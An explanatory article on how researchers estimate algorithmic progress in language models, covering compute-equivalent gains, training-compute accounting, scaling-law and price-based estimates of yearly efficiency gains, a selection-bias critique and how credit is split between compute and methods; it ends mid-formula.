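# Algorithmic Progress and Compute in the Improvement of Language Models

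## How algorithmic gains are expressed in units of compute

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, which it learns to do from a very large body of text. These models have improved for two broad reasons: developers use more computation to train them, and have found methods and data that produce better models from the same amount of computation. If a new model is better than last year's, how much of the improvement comes from each?

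A comparison of two OpenAI models suggests that methods matter a good deal. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, does substantially better than GPT-3, from 2020, on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in subjects from chemistry to law. Yet both took the same amount of computation to train, as Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, points out in an essay. To measure the difference, researchers need a common unit for methods and computation, and most use computation itself. They measure a method by how much extra computation would have produced the same improvement without it.

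### Counting training compute

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model's parameters are the numbers, often billions of them, that are adjusted during training. Nearly all current language models are transformers, neural networks whose attention mechanism picks out the parts of the text most relevant to the prediction. Running a transformer mostly involves multiplying and adding. This work is measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each of which is a single multiplication or addition.

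Pre-training is the first and usually longest stage of building a model. The model learns to predict the next token of a huge text collection, which produces a base model. Post-training is all later training, such as practice on examples of following instructions or on maths problems with checkable answers. Inference is running the finished model to answer a request, which also takes computation. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), capability gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and extra computation at inference, whereas earlier gains came largely from bigger models and more pre-training.

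Training compute is the total number of FLOP that go into training a model. For pre-training, a simple rule gives a good approximation:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from counting the operations for one parameter and one token, as Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to the group's database of models, explains. To make a prediction, the model multiplies by each parameter once and adds the result to a sum, which is 2 FLOP. To learn from the error, it runs a backward pass that works out how each parameter should change, and this costs about twice as much again, or 4 FLOP. (Some models, known as mixtures of experts, switch on only part of the network for each token. For these, N is the number of parameters switched on.)

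The European Commission (2025) gives a worked example in the annex to its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, which explain how to check a model against the compute thresholds in the EU's AI Act. In the example, training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens took about 6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12) ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

When a developer keeps N and D secret, outsiders can estimate training compute from the hardware. They multiply the number of chips by the running time, the chips' peak speed and the fraction of that peak the run achieved, which is typically 30 to 50% for large runs. For OpenAI's ImageGPT, Epoch AI multiplied 2,500 chip-days by a peak speed of 125 trillion FLOP per second and an assumed 30% of that peak, which gave an estimate of 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

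### From a scaling law to a multiplier

A scaling law is a fitted curve that relates a model's performance to its training compute, size and data. The simplest version is a rising straight line, with capability on the vertical axis and the logarithm of training compute on the horizontal axis, so that each step to the right multiplies compute by ten. A raw test score can't keep rising in a straight line because it can't exceed 100%. Epoch AI suggests thinking of a broader measure, such as its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks (standard tests) into one scale.

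On a plot of capability against training compute, a better method moves the line to the left because each level of capability takes less compute. If the compute axis is logarithmic, a shift by a fixed distance divides the compute needed by a fixed factor. This factor is the method's compute-equivalent gain, or how many times larger training compute would have to be to give the same improvement without the method. If the old method needs 10^25 FLOP to reach some level of capability and the new method needs 2.5 × 10^24, the gain is 10^25 / (2.5 × 10^24) = 4.

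Instead of using less compute, the developer can keep its training compute at 10^25 FLOP and use the new method to train a better model, one that the old method could have matched only with 4 × 10^25 FLOP. Researchers call this larger figure effective compute, meaning actual training compute multiplied by the accumulated compute-equivalent gain. If the developer also doubles its training compute, effective compute rises to 8 × 10^25 FLOP. This eightfold increase combines a factor of 2 from the added compute and a factor of 4 from the method. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) applies the same idea to a developer's whole stock of chips, where better algorithms have the same effect as more chips.

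The algebra is easier to see with a definite curve. *InfiX-V1* (2026), a paper on cheaper pre-training, starts from the assumption that each further point on an average benchmark score S, which runs from 0 to 1, costs more as total compute grows and as the remaining error 1 − S shrinks:

dC/dS = C / (α × (1 − S))

Integrating this gives C = K × (1 − S)^(−1/α), where α controls how fast the required compute rises with the score and K depends only on the training recipe. Halving the error multiplies the required compute by 2^(1/α) for any recipe. A new recipe with a quarter of the old one's K needs a quarter of the compute at every score, so the compute-equivalent gain is again 4.

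All of this assumes that the old and new lines are parallel, which they may not be. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, define the gain as a function of compute, f(C), because some methods yield larger gains in large training runs than in small ones. The result then depends on whether one measures how much more compute the methods of 2020 would need to match a model from 2024, or how much less compute the methods of 2024 need to match a model from 2020. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress*, an informal note, observes that people often conflate these two measures even though they can differ. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also distinguishes the fall in compute needed for a given capability from the rise in capability for a given amount of compute.

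The same informal note also shows that, for image recognition, the estimated time for the required compute to halve can differ by a factor of ten depending only on the target accuracy the researcher picks.

### An early use of the measure

The term "compute-equivalent gain" comes from *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023). The paper compares techniques for improving a model after its initial training, including prompts and software built around the model. Each technique was measured on a different test, which made the gains hard to compare. For example, it is unclear whether 10% more on a maths benchmark is a bigger advance than 10% more on a knowledge quiz. The paper therefore expresses each gain as the amount of extra training compute that would produce the same improvement.

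The gain from a technique can be estimated from published results, without new experiments. This involves taking the scores of a model that uses the technique and was trained with compute C, estimating the compute C′ that a model without the technique would need to do equally well, and reporting C′/C. Often the data support only a lower bound. Toolformer, for example, is a 6.7-billion-parameter model that was fine-tuned (trained further on a small, specialised dataset) to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on questions about facts, maths and dates. GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP to train and Toolformer about 1.5 × 10^22, so the gain was at least 20.

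Other estimates used interpolation. One technique trained a checker of maths solutions on human judgements of each reasoning step. The earlier version had learned only from whether the final answer was right, and the change raised accuracy by 8 percentage points. A comparison in the same source suggested that 200 times more pre-training compute raised accuracy by 20 points. If accuracy rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, an 8-point gain is equivalent to multiplying pre-training compute by 200^(8/20), or about 8.

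The review sorted techniques into five kinds. The table gives one example of each, with the estimates from Davidson and colleagues.

| Kind | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Inference cost, as a multiple of the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer | Over 20 on facts, maths and dates | About 0.1% | 1 |
| Prompting | A few solved examples placed before the question | Over 26 on SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks; lower elsewhere | None | 5 to 50 |
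| Scaffolding | LATS, a program that has the model try, test and revise many solutions | Over 10 on HumanEval, a programming test | None | About 80 |
| Choice of solution | A second model picks the best of 100 attempts | Over 26 on a maths test | About 0.05% | 200 |
| Data | Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | About 5 on science and engineering tests; over 67 on maths tests | About 10% | 1 |

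In a summary published under the same title, Epoch AI puts the typical gain at 5 to 30 times on the tasks each technique suits. Applying a technique typically required a one-time use of less than 1% of pre-training compute. The result attracted attention because a developer could apparently get the benefit of a run many times larger with little extra compute.

These numbers are rough and probably too high. The gains were often limited to certain tasks. Toolformer, for example, showed no significant improvement at translation even though it had access to a translation system. Inventors of a technique also tend to report the tests on which it does best. And the ratio can be large because extra pre-training barely helps on a particular test, which makes any other improvement look enormous by comparison. On a hard maths benchmark, a straight-line fit put the gain from combining cleaned data with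 a majority vote over many answers at 1.2 million times. Davidson and colleagues thought some of these fitted values were implausible. They also suspected that the combined gain from several techniques is smaller than the product of their separate gains, but they had too little data to check.

The estimates are now dated because they describe models from the generation of GPT-3 and PaLM, a 2022 Google model. Developers have since begun to train models to produce the step-by-step reasoning that users in 2023 had to request in a prompt. The measure itself remains more relevant, and Gundlach and colleagues build directly on it.

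### What belongs on which side of the ledger

Researchers can seldom observe algorithmic progress directly, so they usually estimate it as the improvement that growth in training compute does not explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this with the Solow residual, the part of economic growth that added capital and labour do not explain. Any error in measuring the inputs affects the residual. For example, if researchers leave out some computation that improves a model, they will attribute that improvement to algorithmic progress.

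This was a smaller problem when the EU drafted the AI Act. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* puts pre-training at 90 to 99% of total training compute at that time. Developers now rely heavily on other activities that can use significant compute, and several of these are hard to classify.

Better data usually counts as algorithmic progress. Choosing better tokens improves the model without changing C, as a better training method would, whereas adding more tokens raises D and therefore C. Epoch AI prefers the phrase "software progress" for this reason. The distinction is less clear when a model writes the data, since that also takes computation. The European Commission asks developers of the most capable models to count the computation used to generate synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, including data they discard. If a developer generates 100 samples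 and keeps the best 10, all 100 count.

Developers can also use distillation, which trains a model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model. The usual compute count covers only the new model's training, so the benefit of the teacher's compute is counted as algorithmic progress. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, call this the "distillation loophole" and want to close it, whereas the Commission's guidelines let developers exclude the teacher's training compute.

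Training compute by definition excludes compute used at inference, so the benefits of extra inference compute also tend to look algorithmic. Davidson and colleagues give the example of AlphaCode, a system for solving programming problems. A version with 300 million parameters and a million attempts at each problem beat a version with 9 billion parameters and a thousand attempts. The larger model had taken about 100 times as much compute to train, so the extra attempts gave a compute-equivalent gain of more than 100. Each attempt by the small model uses roughly a thirtieth of the compute of an attempt by the large one, but with a thousand times as many attempts, the small model still uses about 30 times as much compute per problem. Davidson and colleagues therefore list inference compute separately, and a gain quoted without it can be badly misleading.

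Hardware tuning counts as an increase in compute rather than as algorithmic progress. A team that raises its chips from 30% to 50% of peak speed gets about 1.7 times as much training compute from the same machines in the same time. *InfiX-V1* notes that utilisation measures how well the hardware is used, not what the model learns from it. Lower numerical precision also counts as more compute, because chips run faster on shorter numbers and neither Epoch AI nor the Commission adjusts the compute count for precision.

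Compute spent on failed experiments usually counts neither as training compute nor as part of an algorithmic gain. The Commission excludes computation that helps "only through lessons learnt by humans", such as exploratory research into more efficient training and synthetic-data trials whose results the developer discarded. Casper and colleagues would generally count everything a developer spends on developing the final system, including abandoned branches of the work, but they regard basic research as a grey area because a company's research is never wholly separate from one project to the next. In practice, a method with a gain of 4 is counted as 4 whether its inventors found it in an afternoon or after a year of large test runs.

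## Estimating the yearly rate from released models and prices

A compute-equivalent gain describes one method at a time. To estimate how fast methods improve as a whole, researchers use public records of models' release dates, scores, training compute and usage prices. Most central estimates from these records lie between 3 and 60 times a year, meaning that the compute (or money) needed for a given level of capability falls by that factor each year. Over three years, the low end of that range compounds to a 27-fold saving and the high end to a 216,000-fold saving.

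The estimates differ so much because newer models usually had both better methods and more compute. To separate the two, a researcher has to know how much the extra compute would have helped without the better methods, and nobody has trained a 2014-style model with a 2024 compute budget.

### Adding time to a scaling law

An early study of image recognition avoided this problem by holding performance fixed. Hernandez and Brown (2020) re-implemented well-known open-source models and measured how much compute each needed to match AlexNet, the leading image classifier of 2012. The requirement had fallen 44-fold, according to *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). That is equivalent to halving every 16 months. The method's weakness is that the result depends on the chosen target, as mentioned earlier. Epoch AI explains that early models can reach an easy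 target with a little more compute, which makes better methods seem to matter little, but they might need an absurd amount of compute to reach a hard one, which makes better methods seem to explain nearly everything.

Ho and colleagues therefore fitted one curve to language models at every level of performance. They measured performance by loss, a penalty that shrinks as a model gives higher probability to the words that come next in a test text. They used Wikipedia articles and the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English, as test texts because researchers had used both for many years. They gathered more than 400 models, mostly from about 200 published papers, and found the loss, publication date, number of parameters and amount of training text for 231 of them. They then kept at most three models from any one paper, since near-copies aren't independent evidence.

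The starting point was a scaling law from 2022:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the loss, and N and D are parameters and training tokens, as before. E is the loss that would remain for even a perfect model. The second term is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the extra loss from having too little training text. Ho and colleagues let both of these terms shrink with the calendar year Y, counted from a reference year Y0:

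L = E + (A / N^α) × e^(−α_year × (Y − Y0)) + (B / D^β) × e^(−β_year × (Y − Y0))

A later model thus gets a lower loss from the same N and D, as though it had more parameters and more text. The effective amount of text grows at the rate β_year / β, so it doubles every (β / β_year) × ln 2 years. Effective parameters grow in the same way. Since training compute is proportional to N × D, effective compute grows at the sum of the two rates. If effective parameters and effective text each doubled every 16 months, effective compute would double every 8 months.

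The team tried about 90 versions of this formula. They tested each version by leaving out each model in turn, fitting the formula to the rest, and checking its prediction for the missing model. In the preferred version, the compute needed for a given loss halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This result is widely quoted as 8 months, with a range of 5 to 14. It means that the compute needed falls by a factor of about 2.7 per year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3, and most people round the factor to 3.

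That interval holds only if the preferred formula is right. When Ho and colleagues pooled the ten versions of the formula that predicted best, the central estimate barely moved, to 7.8 months, but the interval widened to between 1.5 and 17.6 months. A halving time of 1.5 months is a factor of 256 a year. In the essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho reports a later recalculation on updated data, in which the central rate is still 3 times a year, with an interval of 1.5 to 64. These estimates constrain the lower end of the yearly rate fairly well, but not the upper end.

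Progress may also have been less smooth than the formula implies. Ho and colleagues estimate that the switch to the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of about 7 (95% interval 3.3 to 46), equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress. Their rate, compounded from 2014 to 2023, implies a saving of around 22,000 times, but no comparison in their data shows a saving that large. Versions of the formula in which α and β changed over time predicted almost as well as the preferred one, so it is hard to tell from the data whether the yearly gain is steady or depends on the size of the training run.

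The rate also excludes later work on following instructions and reasoning through problems, because it covers only pre-training up to 2023 and a model's skill at predicting text.

### Taking the slope from families of models

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which Ho wrote with colleagues at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, extends the estimate to models from 2023 to 2025 and to abilities beyond text prediction. It uses 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks to estimate a capability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark. The two share a scale, set so that a model scores about 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. On this scale, the original GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, and GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, has 2.65.

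The team then assumed a straight line between capability and the logarithm of training compute:

C = k × log F + b

Here C is capability (not compute, as in the earlier formula), F is training compute and log is the natural logarithm. The slope k is how much capability rises for each unit increase in log F, and the constant b represents the quality of the methods and data. Solving for F gives F = exp((C − b) / k), so if b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for any given capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb / k).

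Everything now depends on k. The team estimated it from families of models that a developer had trained at several sizes with the same data and methods, so that compute alone should explain the differences within a family. There was enough data for only three families, all from Meta: LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, with four models in each. Their average k was 0.168, which means that ten times more compute adds about 0.39 to capability. With this slope in hand, the team worked out b for every model and found that it rose by 0.297 a year among models at the frontier of capability. (It left out models that it knew to be distilled from stronger ones.) The yearly saving is then

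exp(0.297 / 0.168) = exp(1.77) ≈ 6.

A developer that never increased its training compute would still gain about 0.3 units a year. That is the difference between Claude 3 Opus and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released about seven months apart.

The estimate depends heavily on the slope k, which differs between model families. LLaMA 2 has a slope of 0.20, which gives 4× per year (95% interval 1 to 10). The original LLaMA has a slope of 0.18, which gives 5× (2 to 10), and LLaMA 3.1 has a slope of 0.12, which gives 20× (7 to 50). A lower slope raises the estimate in two ways. If compute adds less capability, better methods must account for more of the observed rise, so Δb increases from 0.26 to 0.40. The formula then exponentiates Δb divided by k, so a smaller k raises the estimate further. Even rounding changes the result noticeably. With the two-decimal figures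 for LLaMA 3.1, exp(0.40 / 0.12) is 28 rather than 20.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes the LLaMA 3.1 figure as more doubtful than the others but keeps it for lack of a good reason to exclude it. The paper also tests a variant that tracks the models with the highest b at each date instead of the most capable ones. This raises the central estimate to a factor of 9 per year, with results from 3 to 40.

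The increase from 3 to 6 is weak evidence that progress has sped up or that post-training has added a second source of gains, because the ranges overlap almost completely and twelve models from one company are a small sample. Either may still be true.

### A line through the cheapest models

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Aaron Scher, 2025) estimates the rate without k, using the approach that Hernandez and Brown used for images. It combines Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. For each level of the index, Scher selected the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model had. The slope of a straight line fitted to these models, with the date on one axis and the logarithm of compute on the other, shows how fast the required compute falls.

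The lines fell by a weighted average of 1.76 orders of magnitude a year, a factor of about 60, with more weight on the levels that had better data. The median line fell by a factor of 16 a year. Both rates are several times higher than those from fitted scaling laws.

Part of the difference arises because the lines measure catch-up progress, the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a capability that some model already has. A developer that follows the leader knows the goal is reachable, may have read how others reached it, and can train its own model on the leader's outputs. These advantages don't necessarily help anyone build a better model than the best one so far, so a catch-up rate of 16 or 60 doesn't imply the same rate at the frontier.

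The rest of the difference may be noise. Of the twelve levels that produced a line, eight gave rates between about 6 and 26 times a year. The other four gave 2, 70, 210 and 30,000. The rate of 30,000 comes from a line that spans less than seven months of 2025 and begins with Grok 3, for which xAI used a huge amount of compute. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with far less. That gap reflects a difference in efficiency between the two companies rather than a vastly better training method discovered that week, but it still raises the estimated rate of progress.

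Extrapolating from a short interval to a yearly rate makes this much worse. Epoch AI gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. If compute requirements fell fivefold every month, they would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, in a year.

For this reason, the median of 16 deserves more trust than the average of 60. When Scher dropped Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, two compute-heavy models, the average fell to 44 and the median did not change. Other problems affect the median too. GPT-4 is the first model in the data at the four lowest levels of the index. Weaker models probably reached some of those levels earlier and with less compute, but the data omits them because they lacked a score or a compute estimate. This omission makes the later fall in compute look steeper than it was.

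Reasoning models further complicate the estimate. As a check, Scher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B used a tenth of the training compute of Qwen2.5-72B, released seven and a half months earlier, and outperformed it. This implies that the training compute needed falls by a factor of about 40 a year. But the newer model writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers and costs more to run, which offsets some of the saving in training.

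Scher's overall estimate for catch-up progress was 20 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200. Epoch AI reports that a similar exercise in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gave a central estimate of 10 times a year, with results from 2 to 400.

### What falling prices add

Developers often keep their training compute secret, but they have to publish their prices. Prices also reflect the cost of inference, which training figures leave out. But they also depend on the cost of chips and the seller's profit margin (or willingness to take a loss), so a falling price is only partly a sign of better methods.

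Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI tracked the lowest price per token for given levels of performance on six benchmarks. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. That level cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023, and by December 2024 Microsoft's small model Phi 4 had comfortably exceeded it at 12 cents. Prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the benchmark and the level of performance. The highest rate, close to 900, is for matching GPT-4o on the same science questions, and it is based on only four models released within seven months.

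A price per token is also misleading when newer models use more tokens. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, worked out the cost of running a whole benchmark, by multiplying the tokens each model used by the lowest price on offer at the time. Their prices run from April 2024 to November 2025. They then fitted

log(price) = β0 + β1 × logit(score) + β2 × t

where t is time and the logit, ln(score / (1 − score)), stretches out the ends of a scale that can't go below 0 or above 100%. The coefficient β2 shows how fast the price falls when the score stays the same. They fitted it mainly to models that offered something new, leaving out any model that an earlier one had beaten on both price and score.

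On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the price fell by a factor of 5.3 a year (90% interval 2.4 to 11.5). On problems modelled on AIME, an American mathematics contest, it fell by a factor of 11.7 (5.3 to 25.9). For software engineering, the data covered so few models that the interval, 0.7 to 32, includes a factor of 1, which would mean no progress.

To isolate the effect of better methods on prices, Gundlach and colleagues had to remove the effects of competition and hardware costs. They handled competition by looking only at open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Many companies can sell access to the same open-weight model, so none of them should be able to charge much more than it costs to run. The prices of these models fell 4.6-fold a year on the science questions and 4.7-fold on the mathematics. The researchers then divided these rates by 1.43, assuming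 that the hardware cost of a given amount of computing falls by 30% a year. This left 3.2 (90% interval 1.5 to 6.8) for science and 3.3 (1.4 to 7.9) for mathematics, which they summarize as about 3 times a year.

Uncertainty in the hardware correction matters little. Epoch AI has since estimated that chip performance per dollar grew by about 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, and dividing by 1.49 instead would leave both results at about 3.1. The results depend much more on the choice of models. When Gundlach and colleagues included every open-weight model, not only those that improved on earlier offers, the adjusted rate dropped to 1.9 for mathematics and 0.85 for science. The price for science still fell by a factor of 1.2 a year, but cheaper hardware alone should have cut it by more than that. The researchers suspect that many developers were aiming for speed or abilities the benchmarks don't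 test. That is plausible, but it means the factor of 3 describes the best offers on the market rather than the typical model.

Gundlach and colleagues point to three possible reasons why Epoch AI's figures are much higher than theirs. Recent models use more tokens, their own analysis starts later and so misses the first rapid price cuts, and it includes almost ten times as many models for each benchmark.

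The newest estimate is higher still. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), a report for Epoch AI, finds that the cost of a given level of performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. Like Gundlach and colleagues, Roodman measures the cost of reaching a benchmark score, not the price of a token. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a summary of the same work, puts the decline at 7- to 10-fold a year for games and puzzles and 16- to 19-fold for mathematics.

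They also found that the price of a given level of performance falls more slowly over time, from 75-fold a year when models first reach that level to 4.7-fold a year two years later. In early 2025, for example, a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for $0.0004 a question. Roodman and Bye suggest that a company can briefly charge a premium for a new ability, until competitors arrive. This fits the older data, in which Gundlach and colleagues saw prices fall 31-fold a year for the highest band of scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest, though they thought distillation might also play a part. An average over all levels therefore depends heavily on how many of them models reached recently.

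Roodman's figure of 13 comes from market prices and isn't corrected for hardware or competition, so it doesn't contradict the factor of 3. That factor of 3 describes the computation needed to use a model, whereas the 3 from the fitted scaling law describes the computation needed to train one. A developer can reduce the first without reducing the second by training a smaller model on more text.

### Whitfill's objection

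In the formula that Ho and colleagues fitted in 2024, the quality of a developer's methods depends only on the date, so a university group and OpenAI have equally good methods in any given year. Whitfill's *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) shows that this simplification can bias the estimated rate of progress.

Take only the part of the formula that concerns training text, and add a term ε for how far a developer's methods are ahead of or behind the average for the year:

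ln L = ln B − β × ln D − β_year × (Y − Y0) − β × ε

A researcher can observe the loss, the amount of text and the date, but not ε. Developers decide how much to spend partly based on how well their methods work, so ε and D probably move together. Leaving ε out would only add noise if the two were unrelated, but if they move together, the fit attributes the effect of one to the other.

If the developers with the most resources also have the best methods, their models do well for both reasons. The fit attributes both effects to the larger D, so it overstates β, the value of extra text, and the estimated rate of algorithmic progress, β_year / β, is too low. The opposite is just as easy to imagine. A company with better methods might lead the market with a modest training run and see no need for a larger one, while its rivals spend heavily to keep up. The fit would then understate β, and the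 estimated rate would be too high.

Whitfill proves that, under mild assumptions, whether the estimate is too high or too low depends only on whether the best methods tend to be used with more data or less, and finds it hard to say which. The error could be large. In a simulation that used the real dates and dataset sizes from the 2024 study and a true rate of 45% a year, the estimate was 16.5% when the correlation between method quality and dataset size was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. These numbers depend on how much developers are assumed to differ, and Whitfill warns against taking them too seriously.

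One piece of evidence suggests that the published rate is too high. Experiments that vary the amount of text while keeping the methods the same give a β of about 0.37, while the fit by Ho and colleagues gives about 0.04. If the experimental value is right and everything else stays the same, the growth rate is overstated about ninefold. For scale, slowing the whole estimate by that much would turn a halving time of 8 months into one of six years, or a yearly factor of about 1.1.

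Although this argument is rough, as Whitfill acknowledges, the gap between 0.37 and 0.04 is too large to dismiss. The experiments and the historical data differ in many other ways, and Ho and colleagues attributed the low β to the scale of the models in their dataset. Correcting β without changing β_year also isn't a proper re-estimate, because the two were fitted together.

In the essay for Epoch AI, Ho calls the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" but still believes that the compute requirement falls severalfold each year, mainly because different approaches all point to fast progress. Reports from AI companies also point to it, as does a comparison of gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3, which took the same amount of compute five years apart. Judging by how MMLU exam scores rise with compute among OpenAI's other models, the improvement between the two is a factor of 2 to 5 per year.

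This agreement is somewhat less reassuring than it seems, because Whitfill expects the same problem in almost any estimate that relies on released models, and agreement between methods doesn't remove a bias they share. The most useful reply is probably in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, although Ho doesn't rely on it. That study took its slope from models that one developer had trained with one recipe, so differences between developers can't distort it in the way Whitfill describes. The result was still 6 times a year, though it would be more convincing if the slopes for the three families had agreed.

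Whitfill, Snodin and Becker also estimated the rate with a statistical model, which gives 3× per year with a 95% interval of 2× to 40×, according to Epoch AI. Whitfill thinks a real solution would be to run experiments that assign compute or methods at random, or to find an event that changed developers' compute for reasons unrelated to the quality of their methods.

### Best guesses

The table sets the main results side by side. The figures for training and for prices are not measurements of the same thing.

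| Source | What falls | Models or prices from | Yearly factor | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Pre-training compute for a given loss | 2012–2023 | About 3 | 1.8 to 6.3 (95%, preferred formula); 1.5 to 64 (95%, recalculated) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Training compute for a given capability | Mostly 2023–2025 | 6 | 1 to 50 across three model families |
| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* | Least training compute for a given index score | 2023–2025 | 16 (median) or 60 (weighted average) | 2 to 200 (80%, around an overall guess of 20) |
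| Epoch AI | Price per token for a given score | 2021–2025 | 40 for GPT-4's level in science | 9 to 900 across benchmarks and levels |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Benchmark cost, after removing hardware and competition effects | 2024–2025 | About 3 | 1.4 to 7.9 (90%, mathematics) |
| Roodman | Benchmark cost, with no such correction | 2023–2026 | 13 | 7 to 19 across benchmarks |

Ho's best guess, in a February 2026 essay for Epoch AI, is that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2- to 50-fold. This is higher than most of the fitted estimates because it is meant to include post-training, which the public data capture poorly. Ho also lowers the estimate slightly because developers may tune their models to do well on benchmarks without improving them as much at other work. Ho says the estimate is loose and might change from one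 day to the next.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave a lower figure of "maybe ~4x/year" in 2025. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from 2026, lists this alongside the 8-month halving time from Ho and colleagues and the factor of 3 from *The Price of Progress*. Amodei's figure is equivalent to a halving time of 6 months, and the factor of 3 to one of 7.5 months. These similar figures are not independent confirmation of one another, because Ho and colleagues' estimate covers pre-training up to 2023, while the one from *The Price of Progress* covers the cost of running models since 2024. Amodei can see a leading developer's private results, but his figure is a guess and he did not publish the working. Anthropic's safety policy contains an informal estimate of 3 times a year for post-training but, as Epoch AI notes, gives no reasoning for it.

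Ho raises a problem with a rate of 10 times a year in the same essay. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model, came out almost six years apart, so at that rate the methods behind DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times more efficient. Yet both are transformers, and the differences between their designs seem far too modest to explain such a large gain.

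## Dividing the credit between compute and algorithms

The share of language models' improvement that came from better methods depends on how fast methods improved and how fast developers increased training compute. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about 5-fold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6. The rate at which methods improved is much less certain.

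### Turning rates into shares

If training compute grows 4-fold in a year and efficiency grows 3-fold, effective compute grows 12-fold. Taking logarithms turns this multiplication into a sum:

ln 12 = ln 4 + ln 3

2.485 = 1.386 + 1.099

Compute's share is 1.386 / 2.485, or 56%. If compute instead grows 5-fold and efficiency grows 10-fold, which is Ho's best guess, compute's share falls to 41%. So whether compute or algorithms contributed more depends on which rate is right. Ho's 80% interval for the yearly efficiency gain runs from 2-fold to 50-fold. With 5-fold growth in compute, compute's share is 70% at the low end of that interval and 29% at the high end.

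Ho and colleagues similarly compared the 22,000-fold saving from better methods between 2014 and 2023 with the growth in training compute, which was roughly a million-fold. Together, these increased effective compute about 22-billion-fold, and training compute accounted for 58% of that growth on a logarithmic scale.

### Averaging over every order

Shares of effective compute are also shares of capability only if each doubling adds the same amount of capability. On the curve that Ho and colleagues fitted, the amount varies, so the benefit of a better method depends on how much compute a developer already has. To account for this, they used Shapley values, a game theory technique for dividing a group's earnings among its members.

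The calculation starts with an old model and a new one. The researcher changes one factor at a time from its old value to its new one and records how much each change reduces the predicted error. The researcher then repeats this for every possible order of the factors and averages the reductions for each factor.

Suppose the old model has an error of 100. More compute alone would cut it to 40, better methods alone would cut it to 70, and both together would cut it to 30. If we add compute first, it gets credit for 60 points of the reduction and methods get credit for 10. If we add methods first, they get credit for 30 and compute for 40. Averaging over the two orders gives 50 for compute and 20 for methods, so compute gets 71% of the credit.

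Ho and colleagues divided the improvement among four factors: the number of parameters, the amount of training text, and how efficiently methods use each. Between a 2012 recurrent network (an older design that reads text one word at a time) and GPT-3, more parameters and text account for 81% of the improvement and better methods for 19%. Across all the pairs of models they compared, compute and data account for roughly 60 to 95%, and algorithms for 5 to 40%.

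Much of that range comes from which two models are compared. Compute's share is lowest, at 59%, between the 2012 network and another recurrent network from 2016, when training runs were still small. It is highest, at 95%, between a transformer from 2018 and GPT-2, a far larger model released a year later, which left little time for methods to improve. Ho and colleagues found no sign that methods improved more slowly after about 2018, so they think compute's share rose because spending accelerated around then.

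These shares come from the same fitted curve that Whitfill criticised. If extra training text helps more than the curve implies, as the experiments Whitfill cites suggest, compute's share is even larger.

### A regression on 809 models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied newer models and also asked whether some companies have better methods than others. They collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. They then fitted

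ln(y / (1 − y)) = β0 + βc × log10(C) + δ + ν + ε

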